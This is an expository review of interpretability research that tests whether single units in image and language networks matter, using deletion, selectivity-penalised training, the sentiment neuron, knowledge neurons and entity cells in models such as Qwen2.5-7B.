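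For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting them lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and deleting the top 20 lowered it to 53.5. If the network hardly ever mistakes another place for a ski resort, these figures mean that it recognised about 63 per cent of ski resorts when intact, 28 per cent without the four units and 7 per cent without the twenty. Overall accuracy fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent.

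The researchers also tried deleting the other 492 units instead. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent, although overall accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent. Results for other classes were similar. On average, deleting a class's top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

There aren't enough units for each class to have its own set. With 365 classes and 20 units each, there are 7,300 slots, so each of the 512 units is on average among the top 20 for about 14 classes. The network seems to recognise a ski resort by a combination of features, most of which also help it recognise other places. This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that units important to many classes matched nameable concepts best, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. A unit can respond clearly to snow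 and still have a modest selectivity index for places, since many kinds of place have snow.

Attacks on the network also suggest that it uses these units. A change to the pixels too small for a person to see can make the network label a ski resort as a bedroom. In 1,000 attacked pictures with various wrong labels, the units whose activations changed most were those important to the true class or the wrong one.

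### Deletions that help

Some deletions improve a network's accuracy on a particular class. In the digit-recognition network of Meyes and colleagues, deleting one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Deleting a certain pair of units raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.2 points, although deleting each unit alone raised it by only 3.1 and 0.5 points, a total of 3.6.

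In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that deleting some selective units improved performance. They deleted units one at a time from two late layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 and measured the change in loss rather than accuracy. The changes were tiny. Deleting their example of a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051 per cent, and deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293 per cent. They did not show that these single deletions made the network label more pictures correctly. They also tested only the five pictures in each category that the network handled best. AlexNet already labelled 99.4 per cent of those correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent of the full set.

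Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the loss. Deleting such a unit usually raised the loss for its preferred category, while the loss for the other categories fell. The fall was nearly inevitable, because the researchers had picked units whose deletion lowered the loss over all 1,000 categories. The rise for the preferred category is informative, and it agrees with Zhou and colleagues. It shows that a selective unit tends to help its own category even when the unit seems harmful overall.

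In the earlier of the two AlexNet layers, selectivity correlated at −0.43 with the rise in loss after deletion. But half of the units there had a selectivity index above 0.90, and the example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, so the comparison is between selective and very selective units. Fixing deleted units at zero may also exaggerate the importance of the less selective ones, as in the DeepMind experiments.

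Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once and varied the mix of those that remained. Networks with both selective and non-selective units did best, so removing all the selective units would be a poor way to improve a classifier.

### Trees and doors in generated pictures

In a network that generates pictures, a researcher can see what a deletion removes. The generators in these experiments turn random numbers into pictures, and they learn by trying to fool a second network that tells generated pictures from real photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, forced sets of units off and on and measured the effect on a type of object as

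effect = E[ s(units on) ] − E[ s(units off) ],

where s is 1 if a position in the finished picture shows the object and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over positions and pictures. A separate program labels the objects.

Deleting the sets of units found by searching for the largest effect removed more trees than deleting the units with the highest IoU. So the units that best match a concept are not always the ones that affect it most.

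In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used the simpler method, selecting units by IoU, on a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels in 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

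Switching on 20 door units at one position could add a door to a church, in a size and style that suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect. Later layers evidently combine the units' activations with the surroundings, so the units add a door only where one is plausible.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found a similar dependence on context when they deleted units from an image generator. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units could remove most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. They suggest that the generator had learned which objects are essential to a room. Redundancy would produce the same result if more units contribute to objects that appear in nearly every picture.

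Deleting units also repaired some pictures. The researchers spent about ten minutes finding the 20 units most active in pictures with visible flaws. Deleting these units lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas deleting 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time. The units linked to flaws were especially active in the test pictures, so the gain for an average picture would be smaller.

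### Recent experiments with other networks

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) later applied class-by-class deletion to sound in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, using a general-purpose audio model with 36,864 units that was trained on unlabelled recordings. For each unit, they computed the share of each class's recordings that activated it, scaled the shares to add up to 1, and took their entropy. The entropy is 0 if only one class activates the unit and highest if all classes activate it equally often. They selected units that had low entropy and were often active for a particular class.

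In a collection of acted speech, 22 of the selected units were common to anger and happiness. Deleting them lowered accuracy on these two emotions and changed the others only slightly, while deleting 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects. In the music test, the model classified classical music and jazz perfectly, and 26 units were common to both. Deleting these units improved accuracy on country and pop, while random deletions had no effect. Kawamura and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model having relied too heavily on the deleted units. The genres a unit was selected for in this test therefore didn't indicate which genres its deletion would affect.

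Comparison with random units is a fairly weak control, because many random units may be almost inactive on the test material. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports an especially wide gap between targeted and random deletion in vision transformers. Deleting the units it had identified as relevant lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 25 cultural groups and three models. Deleting units sensitive to one culture mainly harmed answers to questions about that culture, and deleting random units again had little effect.

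A stricter test deletes units that are equally selective for a different category. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) does this with a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet, where units selective for the same category form clusters. Suppressing face-selective units made the model worse at identifying faces, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had almost no effect on face identification.

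*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes the comparison within a single input. It studies a network that solves number puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. The researchers fixed the units associated with one of the cells at their average activation. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, and its score before conversion to a probability fell by 11.4. The score for the other cell rose by 0.66. Both measurements come from the same board, so differences between test inputs can't explain the contrast. However, these units are in the final layer, next to the output, where one would expect such specific effects.

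### How both 2018 papers can be right

In a hypothetical network with 100 equally common classes, suppose that deleting a specialised unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one class and doesn't affect the others. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.3 points. If deleting a general unit lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points, overall accuracy also falls by 0.5. The general unit matters more overall, but deleting the specialised unit causes a drop 60 times as large in the worst-affected class. If a network contains many units of both kinds, more selective units will tend to matter less for overall accuracy and more for a single class. Zhou and colleagues found both relationships in the same network.

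DeepMind's team warned that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of the network, while Zhou and colleagues considered such units worth interpreting because deleting them does specific damage. In their reply, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its deletion would harm most. Tested on two other copies, the program was right for 38 per cent of units, far better than random guessing among 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class a deletion harms isn't always the one the unit prefers. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore helps predict what its deletion will damage, but researchers still have to delete the unit to find out.

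## Training networks to have more or less selective units

To test whether networks have to develop selective units, Leavitt and Morcos changed how the networks were trained. Deleting units from a trained network can't show this, because the later layers have already adapted to them.

### Putting selectivity into the training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, called a regulariser, that depends on how selective the units are:

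loss = −Σ_c y_c · log ŷ_c − α · μ_SI.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. Here ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so only the probability of the correct class counts. In the second term, μ_SI is the mean selectivity index,

μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_{l,u},

where L is the number of layers, U_l the number of units in layer l, and SI_{l,u} the index of unit u in that layer. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating the result. The mean leaves out the output layer.

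When the weight α is positive, selectivity lowers the loss, so training increases selectivity. A negative α does the opposite, and a larger magnitude makes the effect stronger in either direction.

Suppose α is −1 and a change to the weights would lower the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22. The second term would fall by 0.13, so the change would lower the total loss unless it raised the classification loss by 0.13 or more. The classification loss rises by about that much when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

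### Less selectivity

For each value of α, the researchers trained 20 copies of a network with different random seeds. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, the 18-layer ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 51.6 per cent with ordinary training and 53.6 per cent with α = −1, while its mean selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy eventually fell below that level as the penalty on selectivity grew stronger.

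On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but even large reductions lowered it only slightly. In ResNet20, a 20-layer network, the mean selectivity index could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. In VGG16, a network of a different design, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by about half a point and a tenfold reduction by about one point.

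The penalty applies to an average, so some highly selective units could remain. With a mean index of 0.22, up to 44 per cent of the units could still have an index above 0.5, if each layer counts equally. In the ResNet20 networks whose index fell by a factor of about 20, the mean was about 0.01, so at most about 2 per cent of the units could be that selective. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence that a network can do almost entirely without class-selective units. The Tiny ImageNet results suggest that ordinary training can produce more selectivity than is useful.

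Many extra terms improve accuracy on new pictures simply by constraining training, so the two-point gain might have little to do with selectivity. The experiments with positive α make this less likely, because a term of the same size with the opposite sign did harm.

### More selectivity

Every positive value of α lowered test accuracy, including the smallest one tested, 0.1. At a strength of 2, ResNet18 networks trained for more selectivity were about six percentage points less accurate than those trained for less selectivity. At α = 5, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

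Leavitt and Morcos looked for other causes of the loss of accuracy. In ResNet20, strong pressure towards selectivity left many units "dead", meaning that they were inactive for every picture and could no longer learn. The researchers retrained the networks with an activation function that prevents this by passing on a fraction of each negative sum, but accuracy still collapsed.

A unit can also get a high index by being inactive for nearly every picture and responding weakly to a few pictures of one class. Such units didn't explain the early losses either, because at α = 0.7 ResNet20 had already lost five points while most of its units were still active for more than 80 per cent of the pictures.

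Accuracy fell immediately even when the researchers promoted selectivity only in the last three layers. Forcing early layers to be class-selective might destroy general features they need, such as edges, but this probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Another possibility is that the regulariser rewards a unit for preferring any class without spreading units evenly over the classes, so many units could end up preferring the same few.

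### Whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could lower its units' selectivity index without changing what they represent. The earlier cat unit, for example, had averages of 2.0 and 0.5 and an index of 0.6. If the network adds 10 to all its activations, the averages become 12.0 and 10.5, and the index drops to 1.5/22.5, or about 0.07. The next layer can subtract the 10, so no information is lost.

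This explanation is unlikely because the researchers found that the penalty also lowered precision, the share of a unit's top pictures that come from a single class. Precision depends only on the order of the activations, which doesn't change if the network adds the same amount to all of them.

The network could also move selectivity from single units to directions by rotating a layer's activations. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

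For the first test, they used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two networks and ignores any rotation between them. They measured the distance between the networks in each of the 190 pairs of the 20 penalised networks, and in each of the 400 pairs of one penalised and one ordinary network. If the penalty had only caused a rotation, the two sets of distances should have been similar. The distances to the ordinary networks were larger for every penalty except the weakest one in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore changed the representations in some way other than rotation, but this test can't show that the change was in selectivity.

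In a second, more direct test, the researchers searched for the rotation of each layer that made the resulting directions as class-selective as possible, then measured their selectivity on other pictures. This maximum was lower when the penalty was stronger. The researchers call it an upper bound, though a step-by-step search can miss the best rotation.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly depended on the penalty. Class-selective directions evidently remained there, even in networks whose single units had lost most of their selectivity. One would expect this, because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of these units. The experiments therefore show that single units don't need to be class-selective, but they don't show that a network can do without class-selective directions near its output.

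Penalising selectivity in only some of the layers gave similar results. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet18 and had little or no effect in ResNet20. Reducing it in the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

### Degraded and attacked pictures

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested their networks on two kinds of altered pictures and found that selectivity had opposite effects on performance for the two kinds.

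The first kind of picture was degraded in ways that might occur naturally. With α at −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on these pictures rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of degradation. Results were similar after the researchers adjusted for the penalised networks' higher accuracy on clean pictures.

The second kind was an adversarial attack, a small change to the pixels calculated to raise the network's loss as much as possible. The less selective networks did worse against these attacks, and the disadvantage became clear as the attacks grew stronger.

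Both relationships also held in reverse. Training with a method that improves performance on degraded pictures lowered selectivity slightly. Training on attacked pictures raised it, and stronger attacks raised it more.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units in less selective networks respond more consistently to small changes in the picture, which would let an attacker who chooses the change shift many units at once. They found that the effect of a small change varied more between pictures and between units in the more selective networks, which fits this explanation. Selectivity may be useful to a network in ways that accuracy on clean pictures doesn't measure.

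### Selectivity over the course of training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why ordinary training produces class selectivity if networks can do without most of it. To find out, they studied how selectivity changes while a network trains. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network made up of four successive modules, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through all the training pictures).

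Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last module it stayed high.

The researchers deleted a module's units at various points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. To compare epochs, they rescaled each accuracy curve to run from 0 to 100. In the first and third modules, deleting selective units did more harm in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second module. Random deletions did about equal harm throughout.

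Ranadive and colleagues then used the regulariser to suppress selectivity in the first three modules, with α at −20. Networks penalised from the start were much less accurate than ordinary ones. Those penalised only from the end of the first epoch, or any of the next four, were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. The penalty was far stronger than those Leavitt and Morcos had found harmful, but it didn't apply to the last module, where selectivity matters most, so the two strengths aren't directly comparable.

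To explain this, Ranadive and colleagues propose that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer. Early in training, activations in the first module were very similar to those in the last module and the output layer. All the layers might therefore learn the same crude shortcuts for identifying classes, with later layers relying on selective units in earlier ones. Once the network learns better features, it would no longer need these units. They conclude that the class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from this phase.

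### Are selective units a vestige?

The rise and fall of selectivity fits this account well, and so does the finding that suppressing selectivity late in training does little harm. The evidence that selective units are useful early in training is weaker.

In the first three modules, deleting random units did more harm than deleting selective units at every epoch, although selective units mattered more early in training than later. Selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last module.

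The harm from early suppression also depended on its strength. With α at −1 from the start, accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. An α of −5 did some harm, and −10 and −20 did a great deal. Leavitt and Morcos had found that a penalty of −1 improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. A network may need some selectivity in its first epoch, but apparently less than ordinary training produces.

When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20, but when they left it on, the network still hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. The first epoch is therefore not a critical period in the strict sense, because missing it does no lasting harm. Selectivity may have surged later, once the penalty was gone, or the network may simply have resumed normal training.

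A strong penalty could also disrupt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. With α at −20, a mean index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. A network that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability has a classification loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9. At the start of training, the penalty can therefore be as large as the classification loss. After an epoch, the network has useful features, and keeping them under a penalty may be easier than developing them under one.

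Batch size raises a further problem. Leavitt and Morcos recalculated the index on each batch during training, and their batches contained about 20 pictures per class for Tiny ImageNet and about 26 for CIFAR-10. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 pictures for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A random batch therefore covers about 226 classes, and about 198 of these have only one picture.

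If Ranadive and colleagues also calculated the index batch by batch, the penalty would have applied to any unit that responded much more strongly to one picture than to the rest, whatever the picture's class. It would then have discouraged many useful responses besides class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos describe large numbers of classes as an open problem for the method.

The results from smaller networks are inconclusive. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity surged only in the last two modules, yet suppressing it from the start still did harm. The third module's surge might have been essential, or the penalty might have disrupted training in some other way. A useful control would penalize some other property, such as selectivity for arbitrary groups of pictures, equally strongly from the first epoch. If that did just as much harm, the results would no longer suggest that the early surge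 has a special role.

I find it plausible that selective units in early and middle layers are left over from early training, but I am much less certain that the network needed them at the time.

### Making claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos draw on these studies in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* to argue that researchers who try to explain networks rely too much on intuition and too rarely make claims that an experiment could refute.

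Their first example is the saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly led to the network's answer. An earlier study found that several methods still produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. Such maps often trace the edges of objects, which look meaningful to people whether or not the network uses them.

Single units are the second example. A striking picture of what excites a unit can lead viewers to assume that it shows the unit's usual behaviour, that the unit does one well-defined job, and that the rest of the network works the same way. Each assumption needs to be tested separately. The first is false for the butterfly unit described earlier, since most of the pictures that excited it didn't show Monarchs.

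The essay turns a vague claim into a testable one in stages. It starts with the statement that selective units are the "foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The prediction that such units exist can be refuted, but finding them doesn't show that they matter. A better prediction is that deleting them lowers accuracy.

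A deletion test is strongest when we specify in advance which accuracy should fall and by how much. If a network relies on single units that respond to curves, deleting them should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective units. If it relies on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective direction should lower that accuracy more than deleting any single unit.

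This comparison slightly favours directions. A single unit is a special case of a direction, so the most selective direction is always at least as selective as the most selective unit. A small difference in favour of directions would therefore mean little. Zhou and colleagues' control had the opposite bias, because it compared units with random directions, which are rarely selective for anything. A fair test would need to include both the most selective directions and random ones.

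The essay also suggests that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand networks. The training experiments support this fairly well for class labels in image classifiers, but they provide less evidence about units that respond to other concepts. For example, the regulariser could leave a unit that responds to snow almost unchanged, because its selectivity index for kinds of place may already be low.

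### The nearest experiments in transformers

All the training experiments above used convolutional image classifiers. A search found no studies from 2024 to 2026 that put the selectivity index into a transformer's training loss. The closest work is on "monosemantic" units, which respond to only one feature, and researchers disagree about whether such units help.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that larger networks perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic units. In language models of three sizes, they deactivated units that respond to French, and the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. But this may be because the larger models have more redundancy.

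They then discouraged monosemantic units during training, including in the transformer BERT. To find these units quickly and without labels, they scored each activation by

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²,

where z is the unit's current activation, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier activations. An activation five standard deviations from the mean scores 25. The score measures how unusual an activation is, but not what caused it. A unit that responds rarely but strongly to both French and tax law could score as high as one that responds only to French. Wang and colleagues report good results on language, image and physics tasks, but these may come from suppressing rare, strong activations in general. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) takes the same approach with models that have already finished their initial training, so it can't test whether they needed monosemantic units during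 that phase.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) make the opposite recommendation in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and an estimate of its monosemanticity based on its weights. They also fine-tuned Llama models on pairs of better and worse answers, adding a penalty when different inputs produced similar activations. On a test of toxic language, adding the penalty raised the share of acceptable answers from two Llama 2 models by 12 and 13 percentage points compared with the same fine-tuning without it. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the answers.

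Yan and colleagues treat dissimilar activations as a sign of monosemantic units, but rotating all the activations doesn't change the similarity measure they use. A model with one unit per concept could therefore get the same score as a model that spreads every concept over many units. The improvement may well be real but unrelated to single units.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines single units more directly, in language and vision models of different sizes. It tests the prediction that units with close matches in other models become more selective, relative to other units, as models grow. Because it compares trained models without altering their training, it can't show whether larger models depend on these selective units or merely develop them.

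## Switching single units off and on in language models

Researchers can test whether a language model relies on a unit by switching it off, as in the image experiments, or by switching it on in a text where it would normally be inactive.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known unit of this kind comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), in which OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads one character at a time and updates the activations of its 4,096 units after each, so the activations after the last character summarise the whole text.

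To see what this summary contained, the researchers trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations. They penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted the sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a single threshold on this unit's activation was 92.30 per cent accurate, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units.

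The unit does more than detect words like "best" and "horrendous". In a complaint that nearly all of something "got lost in the film", its activation fell after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral by itself.

The network can also generate reviews, so the researchers had it do so with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 for every character. With the unit at 1, the reviews were positive, with praise for hammocks and well-fitting trousers. With the unit at −1, they contained complaints about broken or useless products, though some also contained praise. The paper prints five random samples for each setting, and they make it obvious that the unit's activation affects the sentiment of the text. They don't show that the unit is necessary for the network to express sentiment.

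The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 per cent doesn't support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Other units could carry the same information, in which case using them as well would raise accuracy only slightly.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers without the sentiment unit. On IMDB, accuracy fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On a collection of short film reviews, it rose from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent, while a classifier using only the sentiment unit reached 88.52 per cent. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the short reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the one using only the sentiment unit.

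The information is redundant but unusually concentrated, since it takes about 100 random units to match this one. The concentration doesn't seem to be a fluke, because when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, it again developed a strongly predictive unit, with positive and negative reversed.

However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model still had it, so the experiment can't show whether the model could write a convincing complaint without it.

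Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final activations depend heavily on the end of a text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to every short review lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, which is close to guessing. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30 per cent. High accuracy on ordinary reviews therefore doesn't mean that the activations represent the reviewer's overall opinion.

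### Knowledge neurons

Later studies looked for units in transformers that hold facts. Most examined the feed-forward layers, where each unit detects a pattern in the model's running totals, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation, and adds the result to those totals. A unit that responds to "the capital of France" could therefore make "Paris" a more likely next word.

Damai Dai and colleagues searched for such units in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They gave the model sentences with one missing word and scored each unit by its contribution to the probability of the correct word. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, use a version of the same score:

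score = (ā / m) · Σ_{k=1…m} ∂P(kā/m) / ∂a.

Here ā is the unit's normal activation and P(a) is the probability of the correct word when the unit's activation is a. The calculation raises the activation from near zero to ā in m equal steps, computes the slope of P(a) at each step, and multiplies the average slope by ā.

Suppose the unit's activation is 2 and the slopes at four steps are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.06. The average slope is 0.06, so the score is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. With many small steps, the score approaches P(ā) − P(0), the drop in probability from fixing the unit at zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of ablating the unit and, like ablation, can miss a unit whose function other units duplicate.

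Dai and colleagues found that suppressing the highest-scoring units made the model less likely to give the fact, while amplifying them made it more likely. The units also tended to be active on other texts that expressed the same fact. In two preliminary case studies, the researchers used the units to update or erase facts.

The main objection is to the word "knowledge". If suppressing a unit makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", the unit might store the fact, or it might only promote the word "Paris" in sentences of that form. Filling in that one missing word can't show which is true, but two more prompts would help. A unit that stores the fact should also matter for "Paris is the capital of", where the answer is "France", and matter much less for "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the answer is "Paris" but the fact is different. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their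 task covers only explicit statements of a fact, and they leave open whether a model can use the stored fact in reasoning.

A unit can also seem specific to one fact because switching it off has very little effect on anything. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares ways of finding such units in models that process pictures and text. Suppressing the units chosen by an earlier method disturbed other knowledge the least, but it also did less to suppress the target knowledge. A convincing test has to show that suppressing a unit removes much of the target knowledge and little else.

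### Searching for one unit per person or place

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Itay Yona, Dan Barzilay, Michael Karasik and Mor Geva looked for "entity cells", units that represent a person or thing regardless of the question asked about it. They used 200 well-known names: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. The list includes *Friends* but not Jennifer Aniston.

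The seven models tested have seven or eight billion weights each. Three belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others are OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B.

To find a candidate, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every feed-forward unit at the last fragment of the name. They expressed each activation a as a number of standard deviations from the unit's usual level,

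z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over 399 unrelated phrases, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The stability score is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε),

with both the mean and the standard deviation taken over the phrases about one name. The unit with the highest score is the candidate for that name.

A unit with z values of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. A unit with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but scores only 12.5, because its response depends on the phrase. A unit with values of 0.99 and 1.01 also scores 100, although it hardly responds to the name. The researchers used only two phrases per name, and the model has more than half a million units, so some weak units will have nearly identical values by chance. They list the small number of phrases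 as a limitation.

For 198 of the 200 names, the top unit was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that early layers identify which person or thing a name refers to. The score may also contribute to the pattern, because it is higher for units whose activations vary less from phrase to phrase. Activations should vary less in early layers, where the model has had few steps in which to combine the name with the words before it.

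Other checks suggest that the units respond to more than a particular string of letters. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top unit. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a top unit, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The concept cells similarly responded to both a person's picture and their written name, although here every version is text.

### Reversing the Obama unit

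To test whether the model depends on these units, the researchers used negative ablation, which multiplies a unit's activation by a negative number. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and the baseline is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. Multiplying the Obama unit's activation by −3 lowered recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but recall about Trump only to 0.996.

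The Trump result rules out general damage to the model, but it doesn't show how narrow the effect is. The unit might also affect recall about Michelle Obama or Joe Biden.

The researchers describe the result as evidence that the unit is necessary, but negative ablation is a stronger intervention than deletion. Suppose the Obama unit normally adds 5 to a total that later layers use to identify Obama, other units add 15, and the later layers need a total of at least 10. Deleting the unit leaves 15, so the model still identifies Obama. Multiplying the unit's activation by −3 makes it add −15, which brings the total to 0, so recall fails even though the model could do without the unit. Deletion can instead understate a unit's role, because later layers may compensate for its absence. The figure of 0.123 therefore shows that the unit can block recall about Obama, but not that recall depends on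 it.

Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which also checked that the model still worked normally. Only 26 of the 48 people passed, compared with 105 of the other 152 names. George Washington, Mark Twain and Johann Sebastian Bach were among those that failed. The model may represent them with several units, or the stability score may have picked the wrong unit.

### Switching on a unit without the name

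The second experiment tested whether one unit could stand in for a missing name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the position of X, they set the units in one layer to their average activations over many names, then set the candidate unit to

m + α(v − m),

where m is its average activation over those names, v its activation for the right name, and α the strength of the injection. An α of 1 gives the unit its normal activation for that name. The researchers tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the one that worked best for each name.

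They counted an answer as correct if its first word or word fragment was among the model's five most likely continuations. With the real name in place, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 109 of 262 questions correctly, so they tested the injections on those 109. The model answered 63.3 per cent of them correctly when they injected the right unit, and 1.8 per cent both when they used the averages alone and when they injected another name's unit.

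Choosing the best strength for each name inflates the result, but probably not by enough to explain it. If a useless unit succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time at each strength, and the nine attempts were independent, at least one attempt would succeed in about 15 per cent of cases (1 − 0.982⁹), still far below 63.3 per cent.

A more serious concern is that the injection may not reflect how the model normally uses the unit. At a strength of 200, the injection moves the unit's activation 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. The numbers the unit adds to the running totals could then steer the model towards Obama even if they make little difference at their normal size. The averages also already mark X as some person or thing, so the injected unit only has to specify which one. Yona and colleagues similarly say that the injection shifts an existing representation rather than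 building one from nothing. A result at a fixed strength of 1 would be much better evidence that the model normally uses the unit in this way.

### One unit for Japan and the Empire of Japan

Some names in the published list of units share a unit. Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same one, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and all four names passed the negative ablation test. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a unit, but only Troy passed.

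This resembles the Aniston cell's later response to Lisa Kudrow, because in both cases one cell or unit responds to two closely associated things. But both names in each of the three pairs end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. The shared units may therefore respond to any name that ends in "Japan" or "Madrid". Aniston's and Kudrow's names share no such word, and the cell responded to their pictures. The last word can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mexico and New Mexico have different units. It would be useful to check whether the Madrid unit also responds to the club's nicknames, which don't contain the word.

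### Other models

The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table shows how many names passed negative ablation, and how many of those also passed an injection test with up to five units per name. To pass, the injection had to restore at least 30 per cent of the probability the answer had with the real name, and do clearly better than both controls.

| Model | Passed negative ablation (of 200) | Also passed injection |
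|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, reversing a unit also reduced recall about the control name, so OLMo's units seem less specific. Results were mixed for Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. The test with Obama and Trump was too noisy, so the researchers showed one with London and Paris instead.

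The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top unit as the original model for 190 of the 200 names. This shows that the extra training left the units in place. The match isn't an independent replication, because that version starts from the original's weights.

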